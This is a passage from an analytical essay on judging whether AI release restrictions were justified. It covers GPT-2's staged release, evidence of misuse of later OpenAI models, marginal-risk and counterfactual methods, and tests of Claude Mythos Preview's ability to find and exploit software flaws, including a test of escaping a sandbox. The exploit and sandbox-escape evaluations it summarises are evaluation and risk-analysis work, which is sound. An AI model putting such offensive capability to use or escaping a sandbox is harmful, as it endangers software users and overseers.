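The absence of observed misuse lowers the estimated probability that misuse occurred by only a quarter. If there had been a 90% chance of noticing any misuse, the estimate would have dropped to about 2%. The chance of noticing would have to be almost 80% to bring the estimate below 5%.

The 30% is an assumption, and a single figure doesn't show how much the chance of noticing misuse depends on who is misusing the model. The table below splits the same 20% among OpenAI's three groups, using invented but plausible values and assuming that at most one group misuses the model.

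| Who might misuse the model | Chance of misuse, at the start | Chance that someone notices | Chance of misuse, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with few skills and little money | 6% | 70% | 1.9% |
| Builders of scams and similar products | 8% | 15% | 7.2% |
| State-backed groups | 6% | 10% | 5.7% |
| All three | 20% | 30% | 14.9% |

Forum monitoring is good at finding amateurs who talk about their plans, so the absence of such posts largely rules them out. It is weak evidence about states and people building scams. Even so, it helps the critics more than the total of 15% suggests, because the restriction was never likely to stop a state, which could have paid for its own copy. Apart from states, most of the remaining doubt is about people building scams, who had reason to keep quiet and many of whom would not have spent $50,000 to train a model. Evidence about that group would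 do more to settle the GPT-2 case than further searches of public forums.

The observation period was also short. When OpenAI made its statement in November, the full model had only just become public, so the statement covered the smaller versions, the largest of which had been out for less than three months. The Cornell scores suggest that experience with the 774-million-parameter model is some evidence about the full one, but a group that began preparing a campaign in August might not have started it by November. More time helps only if it gives observers new chances to detect misuse. If each further period brought an independent 30% chance of noticing, five quiet periods would reduce the original 20% to 4%. Five periods of reading the same forums would reduce it much less, because a scammer who avoids those forums at first will probably keep avoiding them.

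Jack Clark, who worked on the release, has suggested that the fear was early rather than wrong. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) recalled that the team had made "some very confident claims", although the 2019 announcement had said OpenAI was unsure of its decision. *3rd June 2024* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark's comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of timing it correctly. This is a fair defence of OpenAI's general worry about language models, but it does little to justify the decision about GPT-2, because a nine-month delay cannot prevent harm that a different model causes five years later.

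The assumption that the harm depended on GPT-2 is the least secure of the three. Suppose a propaganda team had trained its own model in the summer of 2019. Nobody would have recorded this as misuse of GPT-2, and withholding GPT-2 would have made little difference to it. The harm would have been real, and the critics would still be right that withholding achieved little, but the lack of observed misuse would not be the reason. The effect of withholding depends on how many abusers had to rely on OpenAI's release, which in turn depends on what substitutes they had.

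### What people did with later models

OpenAI could observe misuse much better after it opened GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, to outside developers in June 2020. GPT-3 was a hosted service, so staff could review how customers used it, which they could not do for people who had downloaded GPT-2. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3. Their aims were much more varied than the political disinformation OpenAI had concentrated on, and included promoting dubious medical products through spam and acting out racist fantasies.

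Both examples fit the 2019 list, which already included spam and abusive content. OpenAI had anticipated the kinds of misuse fairly well but misjudged which would be common, and this affected its safeguards. It limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that such limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. The company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger, which is close to what Zelikman had feared in 2019.

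GPT-3 wrote much better text than GPT-2 and needed less technical skill to use, so it may have attracted more abusers. The fact that hundreds of people misused GPT-3 therefore doesn't prove that GPT-2 had hundreds of hidden abusers too.

Concern about propaganda grew after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses Propaganda and Hacking Risks, Researchers Say* (2023) describes a report that predicted language models would "likely transform online influence operations". Two of the report's six authors were OpenAI policy researchers. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes five covert campaigns that the company had disrupted within three months. None appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes further influence operations, along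 with scams and deceptive job schemes, again over about three months.

Machine-written propaganda is therefore routine by now, but writing does not seem to have been what held propagandists back. They still have to get people to read and share their material. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published two years after the first report in the same series, says that the people behind such campaigns typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models. The evidence on spam is thinner, because OpenAI's reports cover abuse that the company caught on its own services, and nobody can work out from a count of banned accounts what share of the world's spam a model wrote.

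None of these campaigns can be traced to GPT-2; only the Middlebury demonstration, the Cornell surveys, some talk on forums and the copies can. The operations of 2024 and later used far more capable models that operators could instruct in ordinary language. Those operations therefore do not show that OpenAI was right to hold GPT-2 back, although OpenAI's admirers sometimes suggest they do.

If anything, the propaganda campaigns that OpenAI caught support the critics. If propagandists with much better models gained little audience in 2024, propagandists with GPT-2 would probably have gained little in 2019. This is better evidence of a false alarm than the absence of observed misuse in 2019, because it concerns campaigns that people found and examined. But those campaigns may have been the clumsier ones, and OpenAI's models refused some of the operators' requests, which a downloaded copy of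 GPT-2 would not have done. Even so, GPT-2 was probably a false alarm for political propaganda, though it is still unclear whether it was one for spam and small-scale fraud.

### The defence that it was good practice

The decision can also be defended, even if GPT-2 was not dangerous, on the grounds that the field had to learn how to withhold a model and it was better to learn on one that could do only limited harm. Zelikman argued in 2019 that people should work out their expectations on "lower-consequence examples" before harder ones came. OpenAI had already said in its February announcement that it hoped the experiment would serve as a case study, so it did not invent this purpose afterwards to excuse a false alarm.

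Some other developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington explicitly adopted similar staged releases, according to OpenAI. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, on the grounds that it matched what was already public. OpenAI also began working with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits, on norms for publishing research.

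*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access during a staged release, so that testers would not fear losing access if they reported something unflattering. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that some researchers still recommended staged release.

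But cooperation held only while every capable group chose to take part. Shevlane explains that this was difficult because almost all the knowledge needed to build such a model was already public, researchers were spread across many universities and companies, and nobody had the authority to stop them from publishing. The Brown students, for example, needed no one's permission. Three years later Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by offering hosted access before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

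OpenAI did not repeat GPT-2's staged release with its next large model, GPT-3. It kept the weights and sold access, which Shevlane considers the most radical departure from normal scientific publishing among the methods he studied. OpenAI did again start with a small group of users, as it had started with selected partners for GPT-2's larger versions.

The staged release was also poorly designed as an experiment. OpenAI never said what result would have made it stop, so the outcome could hardly have counted against the plan. The reputational damage is harder to estimate. Marcus and others now cite GPT-2 as a reason to discount later warnings, including the one about Mythos. If the release made people less likely to believe such warnings, it partly undermined its purpose as a rehearsal.

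Defending the delay as practice for later releases therefore works better for a short delay with few drawbacks than for a long one, and GPT-2's delay had fairly few. This defence should not count for much on its own, because a developer could make it for any model it held back. An auditor should ask which later decisions went better because of the practice. For GPT-2, the clearest answers are that developers start with few users and that some developers bring in outside testers before a wide release.

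Clark took a different lesson from it. In the passage that Willison quotes, Clark warns against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present. According to an excerpt in *GPT2 five years on*, he now thinks it is far better to argue for a couple of ideas that would be good in any future than to bet on one confident forecast. He still supports a recommendation from the original announcement, that governments should systematically monitor what AI can do and how it spreads. If governments had started in 2019, there might now be better evidence of what people did with GPT-2.

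## What would have happened without the restriction

People who argue over GPT-2 disagree about what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model in February 2019. Nobody observed this outcome, which is called the counterfactual. The harm that a restriction prevented is the harm that would have occurred without it minus the harm that actually occurred.

An auditor has to choose which alternative to compare the restriction with before estimating its effects. In April 2026, Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to every customer without filters, released it with classifiers, or given access to several hundred organisations instead of about fifty. The fairest comparison is with the best alternative the developer could have carried out at the time.

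### Marginal risk and total risk

The counterfactual includes everything else attackers could have used. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore focuses on marginal risk, which it defines as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that an open-weight model creates compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, a language model that accurately describes a dangerous pathogen may add little risk if the same description is on the internet. The idea applies equally to hosted models.

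They propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with the tools people already have.

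In trial analyses from 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for making sexual images of real people without their consent. For software flaws, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. An auditor of the Mythos decision cannot reuse their judgement about software flaws, because Anthropic feared that this balance would change greatly.

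Total risk is all the expected harm from a threat, whatever tools contribute to it. It can be high even when marginal risk, the harm a particular model adds, is low. Before its release, the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same, so on this test gpt-oss added little to what people could already download.

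Releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. If the yearly chance of a serious attack starts at 2% and each of ten releases raises it by a tenth of its current level, it ends at 5.2%, even though no single release adds more than half a percentage point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and points out that developers do not share a common baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects using every available model as a baseline, since some lack adequate safeguards.

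Developers may also count releases that have not happened yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. It also recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

An auditor should judge one developer's decision by marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline of available substitutes, because withholding a model cannot remove danger that comes from other models. Under the evidence standard, the baseline should include the substitutes that existed on the day of the decision and those the developer had good reason to expect. Under the outcome standard, it should include the substitutes that actually arrived. The auditor should also report total risk, because danger can grow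 over a series of releases that are each defensible.

### The selective-labels problem

A judge who decides on bail learns whether a defendant reoffends only if the defendant goes free. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved. D'Amour could use these records to test a stricter rule, because they showed whether the extra people it would have refused had defaulted, but not a more lenient one, because nobody knew whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

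Harm from releasing an AI model can be observed only if the model is released. An auditor can look for released models that caused harm and ask whether a stricter policy would have blocked their release. There is no comparable record for identifying withheld models that would have been safe to release. The released models are also a biased sample, because developers tend to withhold the ones they consider most dangerous.

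Auditors can still use the records to set limits on how many models would have done serious harm without the restriction. Suppose developers considered 20 models, released 16 and withheld four, and one of the released models did serious harm. If they had released all 20, between one and five (5% to 25%) would have done serious harm. The gap of 20 percentage points equals the share of models withheld, and no calculation on the same records can close it without further assumptions.

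Records from a more lenient decision-maker can narrow the limits on what would have happened. D'Amour describes a lender that tries two approval policies and learns from the looser one how some of the riskier applicants behave. An auditor can learn in a similar way when a rival releases a comparable model. But the method assumes that the outcome of one case doesn't depend on decisions in other cases. This is reasonable for most loans but wrong for AI models, because a second good model adds less once attackers have one. A rival's release therefore gives some evidence of what the withheld model might have done, and it also reduces the harm the withheld model could still add.

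### Commey's model of who is delayed

Commey tries to infer the counterfactual from how quickly different groups would have found a substitute for the withheld model. His model separates sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from ordinary defenders and from opportunists, who misuse whatever is public and easy to use.

Under a restriction, sophisticated attackers and defenders may each look for a substitute by stealing the weights, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for a rival to release something similar. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate, λ, so the average wait is 1/λ and the chance of still having no substitute at time t is exp(−λt). The rates for independent routes add, so a new route shortens the average wait.

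An immediate release would instead give everyone the capability at once. If its usefulness to a group is q, release adds, by time t,

q × exp(−λt)

A group's gain from a model's release is the model's usefulness to the group, q, multiplied by the chance that the group would otherwise still lack a substitute. Commey's illustrative rates for obtaining a substitute are λS = 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and λD = 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. If q is 1 for both groups, the gain after one year is exp(−0.95), or about 0.39, for the attackers and exp(−0.70), or about 0.50, for the defenders. By then, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have had a substitute anyway.

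Opportunists have almost no way to get a substitute, so their λ is close to zero and release adds nearly the full 1. A restriction that barely slows a state agency may still stop many casual criminals. Whether release does more good than harm depends on how much damage each group would do and how much defenders would prevent.

The advantage to defenders is sensitive to the assumption that the model is equally useful to both sides. Commey sets q at 1.10 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders in his fuller calculations. The table applies both assumptions to his rates.

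| Time after release | Attackers, q = 1 | Defenders, q = 1 | Attackers, q = 1.10 | Defenders, q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

With the unequal values, release helps attackers more than defenders for the first seven months and helps defenders more after that. Under these assumptions, a two-month restriction, like the one on Mythos, withholds more benefit from sophisticated attackers than from ordinary defenders. The objection that restrictions mainly hold back defenders is therefore stronger against long restrictions.

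It is unclear which assumption about usefulness is closer to the truth. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues tested models on attacking and repairing software in five non-public environments, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. In 92 of 524 follow-up tests, a different attack got through a repair that had stopped the original one. An auditor cannot use these scores directly as values of q, because they come from set tasks, but should not assume that attackers and defenders benefit equally.

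The constant rates are also a simplification. When a rival publishes open weights, attackers and defenders can get them on the same day, but in Commey's model their searches are independent. Substitutes in that model are also either adequate or not, although a weaker AI model may be good enough for phishing but useless for breaking into a well-defended network.

### When release becomes the better policy

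As attackers find substitutes faster, a restriction protects less and the case for release improves. In the simplest version of his model, Commey shows that there is at most one attacker rate, λS*, at which controlled access and broad release are equally good. Controlled access is better below it and broad release above it. The threshold is

λS* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

Here ρ is the yearly discount rate for later harms and benefits, which Commey sets at 0.35. θ is the net loss that release would cause if sophisticated attackers could never get a substitute, divided by the harm those attackers would do if they had the AI model from the start.

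If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so release is better if attackers take less than about three years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, release is better only if they take less than nine months on average. There is no threshold if casual misuse or irreversible losses are severe enough to make θ at least 1, and controlled access is then better however fast attackers find substitutes. There is also none if the benefits of release are large enough to make θ zero or less, and release is then better even when attackers are very slow.

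The full comparison covers the four policies described at the start and varies thirteen inputs, and each policy does best under some combination of these inputs. With the other inputs at Commey's starting values, minimally restricted weights do best when casual misuse is very low, safeguarded open weights when it is moderate, and a defender-first window followed by open release when it is higher. Controlled access does best when misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes.

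The shares reported earlier, in which safeguarded open weights won most often, came from Commey's middle set of input ranges. Controlled access won in only 7.7% of the combinations with narrower ranges, but with wider ones it won almost as often as safeguarded weights, which won in 33.4%. In the middle set, 118 of the defender-first window's 642 wins were by less than 0.01 over the next policy, compared with a typical margin of 0.227.

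How often controlled access won depended more on the amount of casual misuse than on the speed of sophisticated attackers. It won 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest, but its share fell only from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters for attackers. On these figures, an auditor might learn more by estimating how many people would misuse a model only if it were public and easy to use than by estimating how soon a rival will catch up, which is the usual focus of arguments about withholding.

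Commey chose these parameters to illustrate how the different effects compete and did not estimate any of them from data. He lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers and defenders take to find an adequate substitute and how much harm opportunists would do. The answer can depend heavily on these quantities. At Commey's rate of 0.95 per year, 85% of sophisticated attackers would still have had no substitute after the 63 days between the Mythos announcement and the release of Fable 5. If their average wait were two months, the figure would be 36%. An auditor can therefore use his model to identify what to measure, but not to show whether a particular restriction was right.

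### Comparing attacks before and after a release

The simplest way to estimate the counterfactual from data is to count attacks before and after a model becomes available. If attacks were level for a year and jumped in the month of release, the model may have caused the increase, but anything else that changed that month could also have caused it.

A monthly count of attacks cannot separate the effects of the models released in 2026, because they came out too close together. In the ten weeks after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai released V4 and GLM-5.2 respectively. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and V4 came out within nine days of each other in April.

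Knowing which model each attacker used would help, but investigators often cannot tell. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), a study of simulated break-ins by AI agents, warns that agents with the same training data and hacking tools leave identical traces, which makes it hard to identify the group behind an attack. Identifying the model is likely to be at least as hard, unless the model is hosted and its provider can match the attack to its logs.

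Kapoor and colleagues say that an estimate of marginal risk should also anticipate how defences will change in response to a threat. If a release would raise successful attacks by 40%, but alarmed companies improve their defences enough to stop 30% of them, the number of successful attacks becomes 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98 of its former level. An auditor who saw only the totals would conclude that the model had made no difference. An auditor could also overestimate the model's effect, because security teams that have read a frightening announcement may look harder and report attacks they would previously have missed.

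### Comparison groups

Researchers can use a comparison group to separate the effect of access from changes that affect everyone. They measure how much an outcome changed for people who got access, then subtract the change among similar people who did not. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Researchers using it assume that the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups if neither had got access.

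A gradual launch makes it possible to compare people who have a model with people who don't have it yet. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a writing tool that Change.org, a petition website, gave to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia. During those weeks, Australian users served as a comparison for what might have happened without the tool. A developer can allow the same comparison by giving users access to a hosted model at different times, but not by publishing the model's weights, which makes it available in every country at once.

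Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, applied the method to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview. He compared 13 large American organisations in the programme with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. He measured how many software flaws in each firm's products became public each month from October 2025 to September 2026. The 13 organisations' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms.

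Two checks support the comparison. Before the organisations had access, their disclosures were not clearly diverging from those of the Chinese firms. Mosk also repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

The size of the increase still depends on the comparison group. Against 26 large firms outside China, it was only about 40%. Part of the gap is probably due to timing, since that comparison ends in May 2026, when the effect was still growing. Mosk had to stop there because Anthropic gave roughly 150 more organisations access in June without naming them, and some of the 26 firms may have been among them. If Anthropic had published the list, the expansion could have served as a second experiment.

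Mosk's groups also affected each other. After the launch, independent researchers who had searched for flaws in the Glasswing organisations' software turned to other firms' software, including some Chinese products. This would have raised disclosures in the comparison groups and made the measured effect too small. The problem is worse when everyone gets the model. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compared software developers at one company who used AI with those who did not, around three model releases. It found no significant difference, but the comparison could not detect any effect that reached both groups.

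Attack counts are harder to compare than disclosures because successful attacks on newly published flaws are rare and some come to light late. The first public evidence of an attack typically appeared on the day the flaw was published for the Glasswing organisations' products, but a median of 175 days later for Chinese firms' products. A three-month count therefore misses most of the known attacks on the Chinese firms' products. Mosk could rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing organisations relative to the large non-Chinese firms, but not a moderate rise or fall.

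Even if done perfectly, this study would estimate only what selected defenders gained from having Mythos Preview when others did not. Attackers had no access during the study, so it cannot show what they would have done with the model after a public release.

### Leaks and rival releases

To learn what attackers would have done, researchers need a case in which attackers got a comparable model. Leaks are useful because the developer doesn't choose when they happen. If a developer waits to release a model until it thinks the danger has passed, a lack of attacks afterwards may reflect good timing, but a leak can happen before the danger has passed. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA, whose weights spread beyond approved users in March 2023, as evidence that limits on who may download a model are hard to enforce.

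A leak reaches everyone at about the same time, so there is no group without access to compare against. Researchers could instead compare types of attack, since a model good at finding one class of software flaw should most increase attacks that exploit that class. Mosk's results suggest that this would not work well for Mythos. Disclosures of memory errors, the class that AI finds most easily, roughly doubled among the Glasswing organisations, but disclosures of other flaws rose at least as much.

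Rival releases are more common than leaks, and they are the closest an auditor can get to observing the counterfactual. But the rival model has to be a real substitute for the restricted one, and whether it appears to be can depend on the test. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that by 30 April 2026 another developer's model had scored 71.4% on expert hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos. Mosk reports that on a different test, which measures how often a model can build working attacks, Mythos scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model from another American developer, scored 40.7.

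The public version of GPT-5.5 also restricted dangerous hacking requests, so attacks that followed its release would be better evidence of what a safeguarded version of Mythos might have done than of what an unfiltered one might have done. A rival with open weights would be a better guide to unfiltered use, but GLM-5.2, the strongest Chinese open model in Mosk's comparison, scored only 21.4. It is so much weaker than Mythos that seeing few attacks with it would not show that Mythos was safe to release.

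### When no experiment is available

When a harm is too rare for any of these designs, an auditor can instead build the estimate from the separate steps that lead to it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk when attackers have no language model, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement. It then estimates the same steps with a model available, and the difference is the marginal risk. To assess a withheld model, the auditor would have to include existing AI tools in the first estimate. Otherwise, the audit would count harm that older models already made possible as harm the restriction prevented.

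The result will usually be a range, which may still be enough for a verdict. In the earlier example of a 2% chance of $50 billion in harm, if the evidence suggests that delay would prevent between 10% and 40% of the harm, the delay is worth between $100 million and $400 million. A delay that cost $50 million was then justified, and one that cost $500 million was not, wherever in the range the true value lies. The auditor would need a better estimate of the counterfactual only if the cost fell between $100 million and $400 million.

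## Whether Claude Mythos Preview was as capable as claimed

How much harm a restriction can prevent depends on what the withheld model can do. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was far better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities (flaws in software) and building exploits (working ways to take advantage of those flaws). Outsiders had little more than the company's word for this at the time, but they have since tested the model enough to check most of the claim.

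An attacker needs to be able to both find and exploit flaws to use one that nobody knows about, but only needs to be able to exploit one that a vendor has just announced and many customers have not yet patched. Defenders mostly need to be able to find flaws.

### The claim and the evidence on the day

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) set out Anthropic's technical case on the day of the announcement. It reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser" when a user told it to. The oldest flaw the model found was 27 years old, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

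A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The claim about exploits therefore described the bigger change, and Anthropic had better evidence for it. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice. Mythos did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

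That figure overstates the model's range. Anthropic explained in the system card that the test left out some of Firefox's defences and that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos still beat the older models. It could use four different flaws to take control, while Opus 4.6 could use one, and not reliably.

Another of Anthropic's tests covers both skills. The company ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash the model could cause from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest grades, one in grade 3 and none above that. Mythos caused 595 in the two lowest grades and ten in grade 5.

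Anthropic also said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in real software. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as it had in 89% of them.

Standard tests added little evidence about Mythos's capabilities. Mythos solved every challenge that Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, so the test could no longer measure improvement. On CyberGym, where a model reproduces known flaws from a description, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6. Outside testers found that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network. It failed in a simulated industrial system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment).

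On this evidence, Anthropic had good reason in April to believe that Mythos was much better at building exploits, but less reason to believe that it was much better at finding flaws, since Anthropic's best comparison there showed about a twofold gain.

### Later tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos on two simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment. AISI published its April results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It then tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development, and reported the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

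Two new tests more directly measured models' ability to build exploits. *ExploitBench* (2026), by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed software and the official fix, and has 300 turns to build an exploit. A program scores the result on 16 capabilities, the highest of which is roughly equivalent to taking over a browser tab. *ExploitGym* (2026) covers 898 known flaws in a wider range of software and gives the model two hours for each.

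| Test | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Opus 4.6 finished none |
| The Last Ones, May | Finished 6 of 10 | GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May | Finished 3 of 10 | No other model had finished it |
| ExploitBench | Full control for 21 of 41 flaws | None in the standard set-up |
| ExploitGym | Exploited 157 of 898 flaws | GPT-5.5 exploited 120, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 |

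Ten attempts are too few to distinguish Mythos from GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap as wide as six against three about a quarter of the time. The average number of steps completed is slightly more informative about the April version, which averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

ExploitBench shows a much clearer gap. The average scores reported earlier, 57.2 for Mythos and 40.7 for GPT-5.5, understate it because models earn credit for early steps that fall well short of a usable attack. Only one other model on the public scoreboard gained full control, and it did so for two flaws with the help of special software built around it.

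GPT-5.5 scored much closer to Mythos than to Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have been large for the hardest exploits in one well-protected program and moderate across a broader set. The main ExploitGym runs also had standard defences switched off, and turning them on reduced success substantially, though not to zero.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) says that Anthropic itself ran Mythos on both of these tests. The creators of ExploitBench checked the results and transcripts, which makes a serious error in that test's results less likely. On a third test, which Anthropic helped develop, Mythos stole $35 million in simulated attacks on cryptocurrency programs, $15 million more than the next best model. That comparison included only Anthropic's models, so it isn't evidence that Mythos was ahead of other companies'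 models.

### Why GPT-5.5 seemed to match Mythos

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that a comparison some critics had made between Mythos and GPT-5.5 was misleading. The critics had argued in the spring that GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos on many hacking tests, and that releasing GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe.

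Several testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was much stronger. The external hacking tests in Anthropic's system card also used an early checkpoint, so the independent evidence available that day probably understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic was withholding. An auditor comparing two models has to establish which version of each the testers used.

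The best models had also almost reached the maximum score on many of the early tests. AISI's set of narrow hacking tasks included only six that it estimated would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the same limit on computing, and the sixth every time without the limit. Results like these cannot show which model would do better on harder tasks.

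Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The intervals overlap, but the central estimates put Mythos about four months of ordinary progress ahead of GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month. An auditor estimating marginal risk should give the four months more weight than the seven, because attackers would have turned to a rival's model. Four months may understate Mythos's lead over what attackers could use, since the public version of GPT-5.5 restricted dangerous requests.

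Most of the tests in the index measure the ability to exploit flaws. The index is therefore good evidence for that part of Anthropic's claim, but weak evidence about the ability to find flaws, which is the part the best-known sceptics disputed.

### The sceptics on finding flaws

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the prominent security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) said it was "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. A commenter replied that without those details Schneier could not know that the claim was false. That is fair, but Anthropic withheld the data, and its absence is a reason to give less weight to the company's count of flaws than to tests that others can repeat.

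The most cited practical trial involved curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer to have someone with access run Mythos on the code. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), Mythos flagged five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines. Stenberg's team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about documented behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug.

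Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced flaws than earlier tools, and he thought the excitement about it was mainly marketing. He also said that those tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, so the easiest flaws were gone, and that Mythos might do better on other software.

Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that by November the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, about fifty of them since late May. Some may be in newer code, but the Mythos scan probably missed many that were already there. This weakens the common defense of Mythos that curl was so well tested that little remained to find. But the Mythos scan was a single run, whereas Anthropic had run Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD. The curl result is evidence that Mythos doesn't find nearly everything in one pass, but it doesn't show that another model would have found more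 with the same effort.

The curl team's findings also cast doubt on how well Anthropic's systems judge severity. In November, a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Anthropic does not appear to say which model the service uses, and curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. Still, these results fall far short of the 89% agreement among Anthropic's contractors. An auditor should rely on maintainers' judgments, because maintainers know how their software is supposed to behave.

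AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws, made a different objection. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight small, cheap models the piece of code that contained one of Anthropic's showcase flaws, in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight recognised the flaw. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one model worked out the full problem and another worked out part of it.

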